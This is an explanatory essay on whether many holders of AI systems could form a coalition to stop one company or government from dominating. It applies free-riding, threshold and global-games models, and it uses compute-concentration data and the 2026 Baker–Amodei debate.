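# Collective action by many AI holders against a would-be hegemon

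## The question and the terms it uses

Collective action against a would-be hegemon is the attempt by several weaker actors to stop a stronger one from dominating them all. Scholars of international relations have long studied it among states, and economists know a related problem from markets where one firm pulls ahead of its rivals. Capable artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject because of the intuitive claim that no single actor can dominate if many actors hold AI systems that obey them, since the others will resist.

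A student writer at Bowdoin College argues that if no one company owns the model and no one server farm hosts it, no single actor can control who uses it or on what terms. The investor Gavin Baker went further in August 2026, in a public argument with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) traces the exchange to remarks Baker made on the podcast "All In". According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Baker held that if AI is dangerous, the only two remedies are to concentrate it in a few companies and politicians or to spread it as widely as possible. He favours spreading it because, in his view, relying on the goodwill of those with absolute power has seldom worked.

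Spreading AI gives many actors the means to resist, but it does not make them resist together. Suppose one actor controls 30 units of whatever AI capacity matters in a conflict, and seventy others control one unit each. The seventy together outweigh the leader by more than two to one, but each alone faces odds of thirty to one and must choose whether to resist before knowing what the other sixty-nine will do. The claim assumes the two-to-one advantage, which exists only if the seventy combine. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarises a similar argument by the writer Alex Chalmers that decentralisation works only inside a framework that can coordinate local actors, set boundaries and step in when things go wrong.

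### Terms

An *AI holder* is a state, firm, group or citizen that can direct capable AI systems. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) on its own servers is an AI holder. A *hegemon* is an actor so strong that no rival or coalition of rivals can constrain it. A government whose AI-run cyber forces could defeat those of all other states combined would be a hegemon. A firm with the best model and most of the market is not one as long as a government can break it up. A *would-be hegemon* is an actor trying to become a hegemon.

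A threatened actor has four main ways to respond.

| Response | What the threatened actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Resists, by building up its own strength or by allying with others | The United States and the Soviet Union, ideological enemies, fought Nazi Germany together |
| Bandwagoning | Joins the stronger side for safety or gain | Italy entered the war beside Germany in June 1940, when France was close to defeat |
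| Buck-passing | Leaves others to bear the cost of resistance | The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and left Britain and France to fight |
| Hedging | Keeps ties with rival powers so as not to commit to either | A government rents American models for its ministries and builds its public services on Chinese ones |

Buck-passing is tempting because freedom from a hegemon is a *collective good*, a benefit that all members of a group enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. If Canada, Japan and the European Union built AI systems good enough to stop any supplier from dictating terms, Brazil would get better terms too without spending anything, which economists call *free riding*. If enough actors choose to free ride, nobody builds the systems.

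### Three settings and five questions

The oldest setting is a group of states facing another state. In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged middle powers to work together against coercion by hegemons. A middle power here is a state with real resources that is neither the United States nor China. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, applies his advice to AI. A middle power can rely on the United States or China for access to the best models, but that country may exploit the dependence. It can instead build its own models, but the cost is probably too high for any one middle power. ECFR therefore proposes a club that would pool research and computing. No higher authority could enforce the members' promises to one another.

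Firms that oppose a leading firm have an authority above them. Courts enforce their contracts, and competition law may restrain the leader without any coalition, though it can also forbid the leader's rivals to combine. There is little evidence that AI firms already balance against a leader. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets a price war started by Meta and a largely symbolic common front of big AI companies in favour of open-weight models as first attempts to fight back against Anthropic. But a firm that has fallen behind will often cut its prices whether or not it fears domination.

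Citizens or firms facing a government have the hardest time starting collective action, because the government runs the police and the regulators and can punish whoever moves first. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a case from late 2025 and early 2026. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, even while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. To Segal, this looks like an attempt to punish one company and intimidate the others. But the government was also relying on the firm it was trying to discipline, so the firm had some power too.

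These settings overlap. Segal notes that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation, which would set states against a firm. A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that the author had shifted from companies to countries without explaining why a country would end up in control. The author conceded that a faster transition to far more capable AI makes it more likely that a company ends up in control.

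In every setting, the claim that the rest will stop a would-be hegemon breaks into five questions:

1. Is a coalition necessary? One strong rival might be enough, or a court, or a technology that makes defence much cheaper than attack.
2. Would the coalition be strong enough? Seventy small systems may not add up to one large one.
3. Would it form, when each member would rather that the others paid or went first?
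4. Would it hold, when the would-be hegemon can offer members a private deal to leave?
5. Would it act in time?

If a coalition is unnecessary, the other four questions lapse. If it is necessary, the claim needs a yes to all four, and the chances multiply. Let *n* be the probability that a coalition is necessary, and let *s*, *f*, *h* and *t* be the probabilities that it is strong enough, forms, holds and acts in time, each taken on the condition that the earlier answers were yes. The chance of stopping the would-be hegemon is then

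(1 − *n*) + *n* × *s* × *f* × *h* × *t*.

If *n* is 1 and each of the other four is 0.8 (invented numbers), the result is 0.41. Someone can therefore be fairly confident at every step and still expect the coalition to fail more often than not. If *n* is 0.5, the result rises to 0.70, so it depends heavily on whether a coalition is necessary. Improving one answer can also worsen another, since adding members makes a coalition stronger but usually slower to agree.

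### How concentrated AI is

Computing power is the most concentrated of the well-measured ingredients of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that train and run AI) and China had 15 per cent. These figures come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which does not cover every cluster. ECFR and El Periódico's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026) also gives the two countries a combined share of 90 per cent.

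Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave a newer estimate in October 2026, based on tracing chips through customs records. It reported that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's data, it was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

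Ownership of AI computing power, as distinct from its location, is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that most AI computing power did not serve the companies that build frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given time. It warned that the shares used by Anthropic and OpenAI may grow quickly. So the actors with the best models and the actors with the most chips are only partly the same, and a coalition against a leading developer might find its strongest members among the companies that rent computing power to that developer.

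Models are less concentrated than chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, using a list that Epoch curates by hand. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models listed. Of the twenty strongest language models on one widely used index in June 2026, El Periódico counted ten American, nine Chinese and one French. The gap in quality was also small. In March 2026 the top American model led its best Chinese rival by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an estimate that the United States leads China by about six and a half months.

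A small gap in models and a large gap in chips affect a coalition differently. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but chips determine how many copies a holder can run and how long each can work on a problem. Amodei bases his case against Baker on this difference. He holds that AI's structure tends to concentrate power, and that open weights only shift some of that power towards whoever has the most computing power. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes this concentration to scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data, because they push AI into ever larger data centres. Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, which compete with open ones, but the ownership figures support him on who has the chips. They don't measure how much political power comes with those chips.

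### Rivals who unite and leaders who escape

One might expect threatened rivals to unite eventually. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all advanced at first faster than their opponents could coordinate, but all eventually lost to coalitions, some of whose members had little in common besides the enemy. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* acknowledges this pattern and adds that Anthropic's rivals combined are still more powerful than Anthropic.

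Two arguments about AI support the same view. The first, from Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, is that models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so the profits from an invention shift from the inventor to whoever owns the current bottleneck, which changes over time. The second is that attempts to exploit a lead may provoke resistance. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the American government and Anthropic both restricted the use of frontier models within two weeks in 2026, and argues that this sped up other firms' and states' own efforts.

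The contrary expectation is that a fast enough leader gets away before the rest can act. The LessWrong essay calls the critical level of power "escape velocity": beyond it, the leader's power sustains itself and nobody can pull it back. The leader succeeds if

time to reach escape velocity < time for rivals to recognise the threat + time to coordinate + time to deploy their power.

The left side depends on the leader's existing power and how fast it is growing. The right side depends on the rivals' readiness to unite, which the essay calls "coalescability", and the power they would have once united. A coalition that needs six years to get going would be in time if the transition takes ten years, but too late if it takes four.

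The essay gives three reasons why AI would make the left side so short, all of them beliefs it attributes to Anthropic. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will replace much of human labour, so a large company will no longer have to fear a small one with cleverer or nimbler staff. Organisations have so far become harder to manage as they grew, but fast-working agents would ease that problem. The second is that AI that improves AI will make it faster to gain power. As an early sign, the essay cites Anthropic's annualised revenue, which it says rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. The third is that AI researchers better than any human will arrive between 2027 and 2029. On these assumptions, a company with $10 billion of yearly revenue could reach tens of trillions in under four years.

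A commenter added that copies of one AI, or different AIs from one company, can probably coordinate better than AIs from rival companies can. The leader would then add capacity by copying its AI, while the coalition's members would have to negotiate to combine the AI they each hold.

The revenue path is somewhat doubtful. Revenue would have to grow about 5.6-fold every year to go from $10 billion to $10 trillion in four years. Anthropic's reported growth was faster than that, but $10 trillion is close to a tenth of the world's output, and customers would need to have that much to spend. Epoch AI expects that after the next few years, continued scaling would require an economic transformation. Revenue is also a poor measure of whether a government could still shut a company down, and the essay doesn't estimate the threshold for escape velocity.

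Its historical evidence is also open to doubt. Napoleon, Hitler and Imperial Japan are all examples of failed bids for hegemony, so they cannot show how often such bids succeed. It is unclear whether these powers gave their enemies time to unite by slowing down, since they slowed down partly because their enemies were already fighting them.

Anthropic does not present itself as a would-be hegemon. Baker had claimed on the podcast that Amodei told staff Anthropic might one day be the only private company left. TechFeed reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called this baseless and said the company most fears a concentration of economic power. Amodei rejects the choice between concentrating AI and spreading it. He wants rules that bind the frontier companies hardest and leave room for open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight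 AI ban* (2026) reports him saying he would not ban them. If such rules worked, a coalition of AI holders might be unnecessary, at least against a firm, but the rules would offer much less protection against the government that writes them.

No coalition of AI holders has yet faced an actor close to hegemony, so the evidence on the five questions comes from related cases. Formal models of free riding, coordination and bribery describe when a coalition forms and holds. Contest models and capability tests give evidence about its strength, and growth models about how long it has to act. Comparative history covers how often states have balanced against a dominant power, including cases where resistance failed, such as the Qin conquest of China and the rise of Rome. Studies of alliances against dominant technology firms extend the comparison to markets. Researchers have observed behaviour more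 closely in laboratory experiments with people, trials of AI systems as negotiators and verifiers, and field studies of how technology changes people's ability to organise. What governments did in 2025 and 2026 about their dependence on AI suppliers is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period.

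## Models of free riding: who pays for resistance

The economist Olson (1965) gave the best-known account of free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that the members of a large group may all be rational and agree fully on what they want, yet still do nothing to get it.

### Olson's argument

Suppose a collective good is worth *V* to a whole group and costs *C* to provide, and one member receives a fraction *F* of the group's gain. If that member provides the good alone, it bears the full cost but gains only its own fraction. It will therefore act alone only if

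*F* × *V* > *C*.

In a group of a thousand equal members, each member's share of the benefit, *F*, is 0.001, so the good would have to be worth more than a thousand times its cost before a member would gain by paying for it alone. A member also does better to free ride than to pay a small part of the cost, because one small contribution makes no noticeable difference to whether the group gets the good. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious value of law and order, so states have to tax.

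Small groups are better at providing collective goods. Each member gets a larger share of the gain, so it is more likely that one or a few of them will find the good worth providing themselves, and a small group is also easier to organise. Each member also has a reason to keep contributing, because the others would notice if it stopped and may stop too. Even so, Olson thought a group could either succeed or fail when its members notice each other's choices but none would provide the good alone. A dozen middle powers would probably be in that position, but the citizens of a large country would not, because none of them would notice one more or one fewer contributor.

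Olson's solution for large groups is the *selective incentive*, a reward that only contributors receive or a penalty that only non-contributors face. The state, for example, punishes people who don't pay their taxes. An association can instead offer its members something that outsiders cannot get, and use their dues to pursue the common aim.

### Ten holders and a bill of 60

Suppose ten AI holders would each gain 10 if someone stopped the would-be hegemon, and stopping it costs 60. Resistance is worth 100 to the group, 40 more than it costs, but no single holder will spend 60 to gain 10.

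If one of the ten gains 70 instead, it will pay the whole 60 and keep 10. The other nine gain 10 each and pay nothing. Olson calls this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, although he intends no moral judgement. It makes resistance more likely, but resistance then depends on one holder. If the cost rose to 75, that holder would no longer pay alone, even though the group would gain 160.

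Suppose instead that all ten holders gain 10 if resistance succeeds, but it succeeds only if every one of them contributes 6. If the other nine contribute, the tenth nets 4 by contributing and nothing by refusing, so it contributes. If the others refuse, it would lose 6 by contributing and achieve nothing, so it refuses too. Universal contribution and universal refusal are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no holder can do better by changing its own choice alone. Nobody can free ride here, but resistance still depends on each holder believing that the others will contribute.

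Holders could create this situation deliberately by signing a pledge that binds nobody until all ten have signed. Olson saw a problem with such pledges. If the coalition needs every signature, each member can hold out for most of the surplus of 40, and if several try, the deal may collapse. Dropping the unanimity requirement brings back free riding. Seven holders could raise the 60 by contributing about 8.6 each and still come out ahead, so up to three can stay out without ruining the project, and every holder would prefer to be one of them.

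A fine of 7 on any holder that refuses to contribute 6 to resistance would prevent free riding, provided someone has the power to collect it. A reward is harder to finance because the members' own dues have to cover it. If the coalition can give each member access to an AI model that is worth 8 to the member and costs 1 to supply, it can charge dues of 7, spend 6 of that on resistance, and still leave members better off than if they hadn't joined. If access were worth only 5, holders would not join, because the dues would exceed its value.

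### Alliances and their largest member

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) applied this reasoning to states. In its model, each ally treats the others' forces as free defence and buys more only until another unit costs as much as it is worth to that ally alone. A large country values an extra unit more than a small one does. Other things being equal, a member twice as big gains twice as much from it (Zeckhauser 2015). Once the large country has bought what it wants, the small one has little reason to add anything. The alliance also buys too little overall, because no member counts the benefit to the others.

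Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected larger allies to spend a larger *share* of their income on defence, and tested this on fourteen NATO members using figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between a country's size and its defence share was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. That is statistically significant, but with only fourteen countries, one country can change the result. Leaving out the United States lowers the correlation to 0.36, which is not significant, and leaving out Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent. It was fighting the independence movement in Angola, which gave it a reason to spend that had nothing to do with the alliance.

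NATO's members agreed in advance what percentage of the bill each would pay for shared depots and pipelines, so a country that wanted one more pipeline paid only part of its cost. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and larger countries paid a smaller share of their income (a correlation of −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser attribute much of this reversal to the cost-sharing rule. They also acknowledge that the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, so the smaller members had other reasons to pay.

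Free riding may also decline when danger is extreme. Britain did not cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew. AI holders might likewise stop leaving resistance to each other once a would-be hegemon clearly threatened their independence, although by then they might have little time to act.

The pattern in NATO has varied since. From 1999 to 2009 there was almost no sign that richer allies carried the defence burden of poorer ones, though some appeared in 2010. The Dutch think tank HCSS still sees Europe's lower spending as a sign of free riding. The Atlantic Council's *No 'free-riding' here* disputes this. In 2021 the United States spent $766 billion on defence, more than twice as much as all the other members together, and President Biden repeatedly promised to defend them. The Atlantic Council argues that if European governments were free riding, they should have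 relaxed in 2022. Most members instead raised their spending or planned to. But Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and a greater threat should raise spending even among free riders. The increases show that allies respond to danger, but not how much they would have spent without the American guarantee.

### How contributions combine

In the examples so far, contributions are added together, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. Suppose three holders contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort.

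| Rule | What the group gets | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16, the total | Holders move their spending away from the would-be hegemon, and each purchase withheld reduces its revenue |
| Weakest link | 2, the smallest contribution | Holders patch software that they all use on a shared network, and an attacker enters through whoever patches worst |
| Best shot | 9, the largest contribution | Holders train a frontier model for joint use, and the group relies on the best one |

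Free riding should be least common under the weakest-link rule, where everyone is only as secure as the least careful holder. A holder that neglects its patches lowers its own security too, and cannot rely on more careful neighbours to make up for it. Nor does anyone gain by doing much more than the least careful holder. Large groups are at a serious disadvantage. If each holder independently has a 95 per cent chance of patching in time, the chance that all of them do is 60 per cent for ten holders but only 3 per cent for seventy. The stronger members may then do better to patch the weaker members' systems for them than to improve their own.

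Under the best-shot rule, everyone except the strongest contributor is tempted to do nothing. Nine mediocre models add little to one very good model that all ten holders can use. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as expected, that free riding was worst under best shot.

A joint frontier model also shows how two rules can apply to one project. The group benefits only from its best model, but if no middle power can afford to train that model alone, the sum of the members' contributions has to cover its cost. The members then face the same problem as with the bill of 60, except that they also have to agree on a single project. Ten governments that each insist on a national champion could spend more than the joint model would have cost without producing anything as good.

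### Whether larger groups are weaker

Olson's claim that larger groups do worse is the most disputed part of his theory. Oliver and Marwell (1988) objected that it depends on *jointness of supply*, the extent to which a good can serve more people at little or no extra cost. If stopping the would-be hegemon costs 60 whether that protects ten holders or a hundred, new holders don't reduce the protection the others get, and one of them may value protection enough to pay the full 60.

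Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, worked out the conditions in a model where groups compete. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort made by all sides. Each member's prize has a public part, which every member enjoys in full, and a private part, which the members divide among themselves. Let θ be the public part's share of what a member receives. The other important quantity is how fast the cost of extra effort rises. Esteban and Ray measure this by an elasticity, α. If α is 0, every unit of effort costs the same. If α is 1, doubling one's effort doubles the cost of the next unit, so that total cost grows with the square of effort. They prove that adding members raises a group's chance of winning if

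θ ≥ 1 − α.

When each extra unit of effort costs a holder more than the last, dividing the same effort among more holders lowers the total cost. If cost equals the square of effort, one holder that supplies ten units bears a cost of 100, while ten holders that supply one unit each bear a total cost of 10.

To see how much this matters, put seventy equal holders against a single opponent in Esteban and Ray's model. The opponent has the same costs as each holder, so the only thing that holds the seventy back is free riding. If the prize is public, the opponent values winning as much as each holder does. If it is private, the opponent values it as much as all seventy together. The seventy then win with these probabilities:

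| Cost of effort | Purely public prize | Purely private prize |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per unit (α = 0) | 50% | 1.4% |
| Grows with the square of effort (α = 1) | 89% | 50% |
| Grows with the cube of effort (α = 2) | 94% | 80% |

Freedom from a hegemon is mostly a public prize, so the middle column applies. With constant costs, the seventy together make no more effort than the single opponent. With rising costs, their numbers help a great deal, though each contributes less than it would in a smaller group.

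It is uncertain which row fits AI. Esteban and Ray expect costs to rise steeply when people give their own time, since a day has only 24 hours, and less steeply when wealthy groups give money. AI might move many groups towards the first row. A holder that can rent as many AI agents as it likes at a fixed price doesn't run out of hours, so the advantage of spreading the work shrinks. A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect by making each additional agent more expensive than the last.

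Esteban and Ray also show that if the prize is purely private, members of larger groups are worse off on average, even when their group is more likely to win. Firms that combine to take over a leader's customers therefore have a reason to keep their alliance small, while governments that combine to stay independent have much less reason to turn newcomers away.

Empirical evidence does not support a simple rule about group size either. *Group Size and Collective Action* covers 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard community forests together, and reports that medium-sized villages organised this monitoring much more successfully than small or large ones. In the laboratory experiments of *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people still supplied a collective good.

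### Who would pay to resist an AI hegemon

Large states and rival frontier developers have the most concentrated interest in resisting. A hegemon could end a government's independence or shut a developer out of its market, and some of these actors have the resources to resist on a large scale alone. The cloud companies that own most AI chips also have much to lose, because a hegemon could dictate what they charge. Small states, ordinary firms and citizens have a more diffuse interest. A citizen may personally have as much at stake as anyone else, but that stake is tiny compared with the cost of stopping a government or a giant company.

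The would-be hegemon has the most concentrated interest. Esteban and Ray quote an example from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The recipient will fight hard for the measure, while the thousand will resist it weakly. A would-be hegemon likewise keeps most of what it wins, while each opponent gets only part of the benefit of its own resistance.

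The holders most willing to pay for resistance may also be the least trustworthy allies. A rival developer that brings down the leader might take its place, leaving the others with a new hegemon. If the would-be hegemon is the only very large holder, the resistance has no equivalent of the member that gains 70. Smaller holders could create one by merging. In the earlier example, seven holders that gain 10 each would together gain 70 and be willing to pay for resistance. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly suggested that a union of NATO's smaller members would contribute more than the same countries did separately. But each of the ten holders would still rather be one of the three outside the merger.

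A coalition could also offer its members private benefits, such as access to a joint model, computing time, early warning of security flaws or a guaranteed supply of chips. Firms might join to win government contracts or for other commercial reasons. An existing body such as the European Union or NATO has an advantage because it is already organised and gives its members other reasons to stay.

Access to a joint model seems the most promising of these benefits, because a trained model can serve extra members fairly cheaply. It works as an incentive only if the coalition can exclude those who don't pay. Publishing the model's weights would spread AI but also let anyone use the model without joining. Even a closed model has to compete with whatever the would-be hegemon sells. In the example, the coalition charges 7 for access that costs 1 to supply, because it needs the other 6 to fund resistance.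 A would-be hegemon with an equally good model could charge 2 and still make a profit.

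## Models of coordination: when each waits for the others

In a coordination problem, each holder is willing to resist, but only alongside enough others. This differs from free-riding, where each holder would like the others to resist in its place. A government that drops a dominant AI supplier on its own, for example, loses access to the best models and hardly hurts the supplier. If thirty governments drop it together, the supplier loses much of its revenue and has to negotiate. Each government prefers joint resistance to submission, but prefers submission to resisting alone, so all thirty may submit even though none wants to.

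Fines and rewards reduce free riding because they change what a holder gains by contributing. In a pure coordination problem, each holder already gains by contributing if the others do too, so its belief about the others has to change instead.

### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot. A hundred people stand in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

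If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises by only a hundredth. Granovetter points out that journalists would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

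These jumps also occur with less artificial thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of a hundred people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, no more than about six people act. Just above that, nearly all hundred do, because a wider spread puts more people at the low end, where the process starts. The outcome also depends on who happens to be present. If every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common in a city, more than half of randomly gathered crowds of a hundred will produce no rioters or only one, because they lack anyone who would start or anyone who would join the first rioter.

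Thresholds depend partly on what a person stands to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with tenure. Similarly, among AI holders, a hospital that keeps its records on the would-be hegemon's cloud would likely have a higher threshold than a state with its own chips. Anyone building a coalition should look for gaps in the early movers' thresholds rather than try to raise average enthusiasm. In the second crowd, persuading one person to follow a single rioter instead of waiting for two would bring in everyone else.

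People also pay more attention to some actors than to others. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50 per cent sees 48 people out of a hundred rioting. If they are all strangers, she stays out. If she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend double, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. Governments probably give extra weight to what their allies do. But such ties can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd in which all hundred people had rioted, the most common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter.

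### Hidden preferences and common knowledge

Granovetter's rioters respond to what others have already done and do not look ahead. In the second crowd, a person with threshold 2 who looked ahead would have good reason to join the first rioter, because she would see that doing so would bring in the other person with threshold 2, then the person with threshold 3, and so on. But she would need to know the others' thresholds, which people often hide.

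The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of model to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989. Citizens who disliked their government supported it in public because dissent was dangerous, so everyone underestimated how many others would join a protest. A few visible protests could then set off a cascade that surprised both the government and its opponents. Firms that depend on one AI supplier also have a reason to keep their complaints private, so a lack of open resistance doesn't show whether a single defection would start a revolt.

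Even holders that know each other's preferences may fail to act. The game theorist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that coordination requires *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Canada, Japan and South Korea will each restrict a supplier only if the other two do. Each privately tells the others that it is ready. Japan now knows that all three are ready, but it doesn't know whether South Korea has heard from Canada. If South Korea hasn't, it will hold back, so Japan may hold back too. A joint press conference solves this because each government sees the others hear the same announcement. A public ceremony or a mass demonstration can also create common knowledge, even if people learn nothing new about the ruler from it.

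### A line that everyone recognises

Even if all holders are willing to resist, they must still agree on what to resist. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In the basic model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two citizen groups to stay in power. If the ruler violates one group's rights, both groups decide whether to challenge him. If both do, he backs down or loses power. If only one does, the challenge fails and that group ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. The ruler therefore does best to violate one group's rights and hope that the other stays quiet.

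The unharmed group may still have a reason to help, since it could be next. Suppose each group loses 1 by joining a challenge, and a ruler who gets away with a violation takes 5 from the victim. Suppose also that if group A helps B now, the ruler will leave both alone afterwards, but if A refuses, B will not help A later. A does better to help if it thinks its chance of being the next victim is more than one in five. But if A expects B to give in, A would lose 1 for nothing by helping, so both mutual defence and mutual passivity can last.

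The groups must also agree on what counts as a violation. If A thinks a new tax on B is lawful, it will stay quiet, and B will see this as a betrayal. A constitution helps by settling this in advance. Once each group knows what the other will resist, the ruler has a selfish reason to stay within the limits, and Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast likewise object to treating law simply as the product of a government strong enough to enforce it. Their approach suits states that face a would-be hegemon, because no government stands above them.

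An AI hegemon might never commit one obvious violation. Suppose it makes twenty small gains. Each holder loses 1 from every gain, and would lose 5 by joining the others in resistance. No single gain is worth resisting for its own sake, but each holder loses 20 in total. Holders that look ahead will want to stop the process at some point, but if one prefers to act at the third gain and another at the tenth, the earlier one will act alone. If they agreed on a line, they would all know when to act.

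The line could be a limit on capacity, such as the share of the world's AI computing power that one actor controls. Holders could set it low enough to act while they still have the means. But they would argue about how to measure that share, and if they counted the chips on each country's territory, the United States would already be over a limit of one half.

A line based on conduct, such as cutting off a customer to extract a political concession or attacking a coalition member's networks, is easier to recognise. But a patient would-be hegemon could avoid such acts until it was strong enough to ignore the reaction. Conduct can also be ambiguous. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, other firms could see either a threat to all of them or a quarrel over one contract.

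Combining the two might work better. Holders could agree to require inspections of any actor above a certain capacity and to treat a refusal as a violation. An actor whose capacity rose gradually would then have to either accept or refuse inspections, and everyone could observe which it did.

### Resistance when nobody is sure of the odds

Holders will rarely know exactly how many of them it takes to stop a would-be hegemon. *Global games* are coordination games in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate information about the situation. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the theory and applies it to bank runs and currency attacks. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) gives a version that also fits a revolt against a ruler.

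The would-be hegemon's strength, θ, is the share of holders that must resist to stop it. The ratio *c* is what a holder gives up by resisting divided by what it gains if resistance succeeds. With the gain set at 1, a holder that resists gets 1 − *c* if resistance succeeds and −*c* if it fails, while a holder that stays out gets 0. Resisting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is at least *c*.

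If θ lies between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, everyone resisting and nobody resisting are both equilibria. If each holder's private estimate of θ instead contains a small random error, only one equilibrium remains. A holder with a very low estimate thinks resistance will succeed however few join, so it resists. A holder with a slightly higher estimate can count on some holders like that, so it resists too, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates. At the other end, holders that think even universal resistance would fail stay out, which leads holders with slightly lower estimates to stay out as well, and so on down. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, with holders resisting if their estimates are below it and staying out if they are above it.

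To find the cutoff, consider a holder whose estimate is exactly there. It has no idea how its error compares with the others' errors. The share of holders with lower estimates, who will resist, is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share is at least θ is 1 − θ. At the cutoff that chance must equal *c*, so the critical strength is

θ* = 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.3, holders stop any would-be hegemon weaker than 0.7, meaning one that fewer than 49 of seventy holders could stop. If *c* is 0.8, they stop only those weaker than 0.2, which fewer than 14 holders could stop. An actor that 40 of the seventy could stop would therefore survive in the second case, although all seventy would be better off if they resisted together. Holders can behave this way without following the whole chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin show that it is enough for each holder to estimate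 θ, treat every level of participation as equally likely, and choose its best response.

Free riding makes resistance harder by raising *c*, because the only gain that counts is what a holder gets from resisting beyond what it would have received as a bystander. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) includes this difference in its model. In the following example, success is worth 8 to each holder that resisted, and resisting costs 2.4 whether or not it succeeds.

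| Value of success to a bystander | Effective *c* | Would-be hegemons that holders stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Those weaker than 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Those weaker than 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Those weaker than 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | None, because no holder resists |

Freedom from a hegemon is mostly a collective good, so AI holders are probably in one of the lower rows unless a coalition also offers selective incentives.

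Free riding also makes talk less credible. Morris and Shin consider two players that can exchange messages before choosing whether to act. If each gains from the other's action even when it does nothing itself, a player that plans to stay out still has a reason to encourage the other, so the other has less reason to believe what it hears. A public commitment would be more convincing if breaking it would hurt the player that made it.

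Public information has a larger effect than private information of the same quality, because each holder knows that the others have seen it. If it is precise enough, it brings back the two equilibria. Let α be the precision of public information and β the precision of private information, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Angeletos and colleagues show that there is always a single equilibrium only if

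β ≥ α² / 2π.

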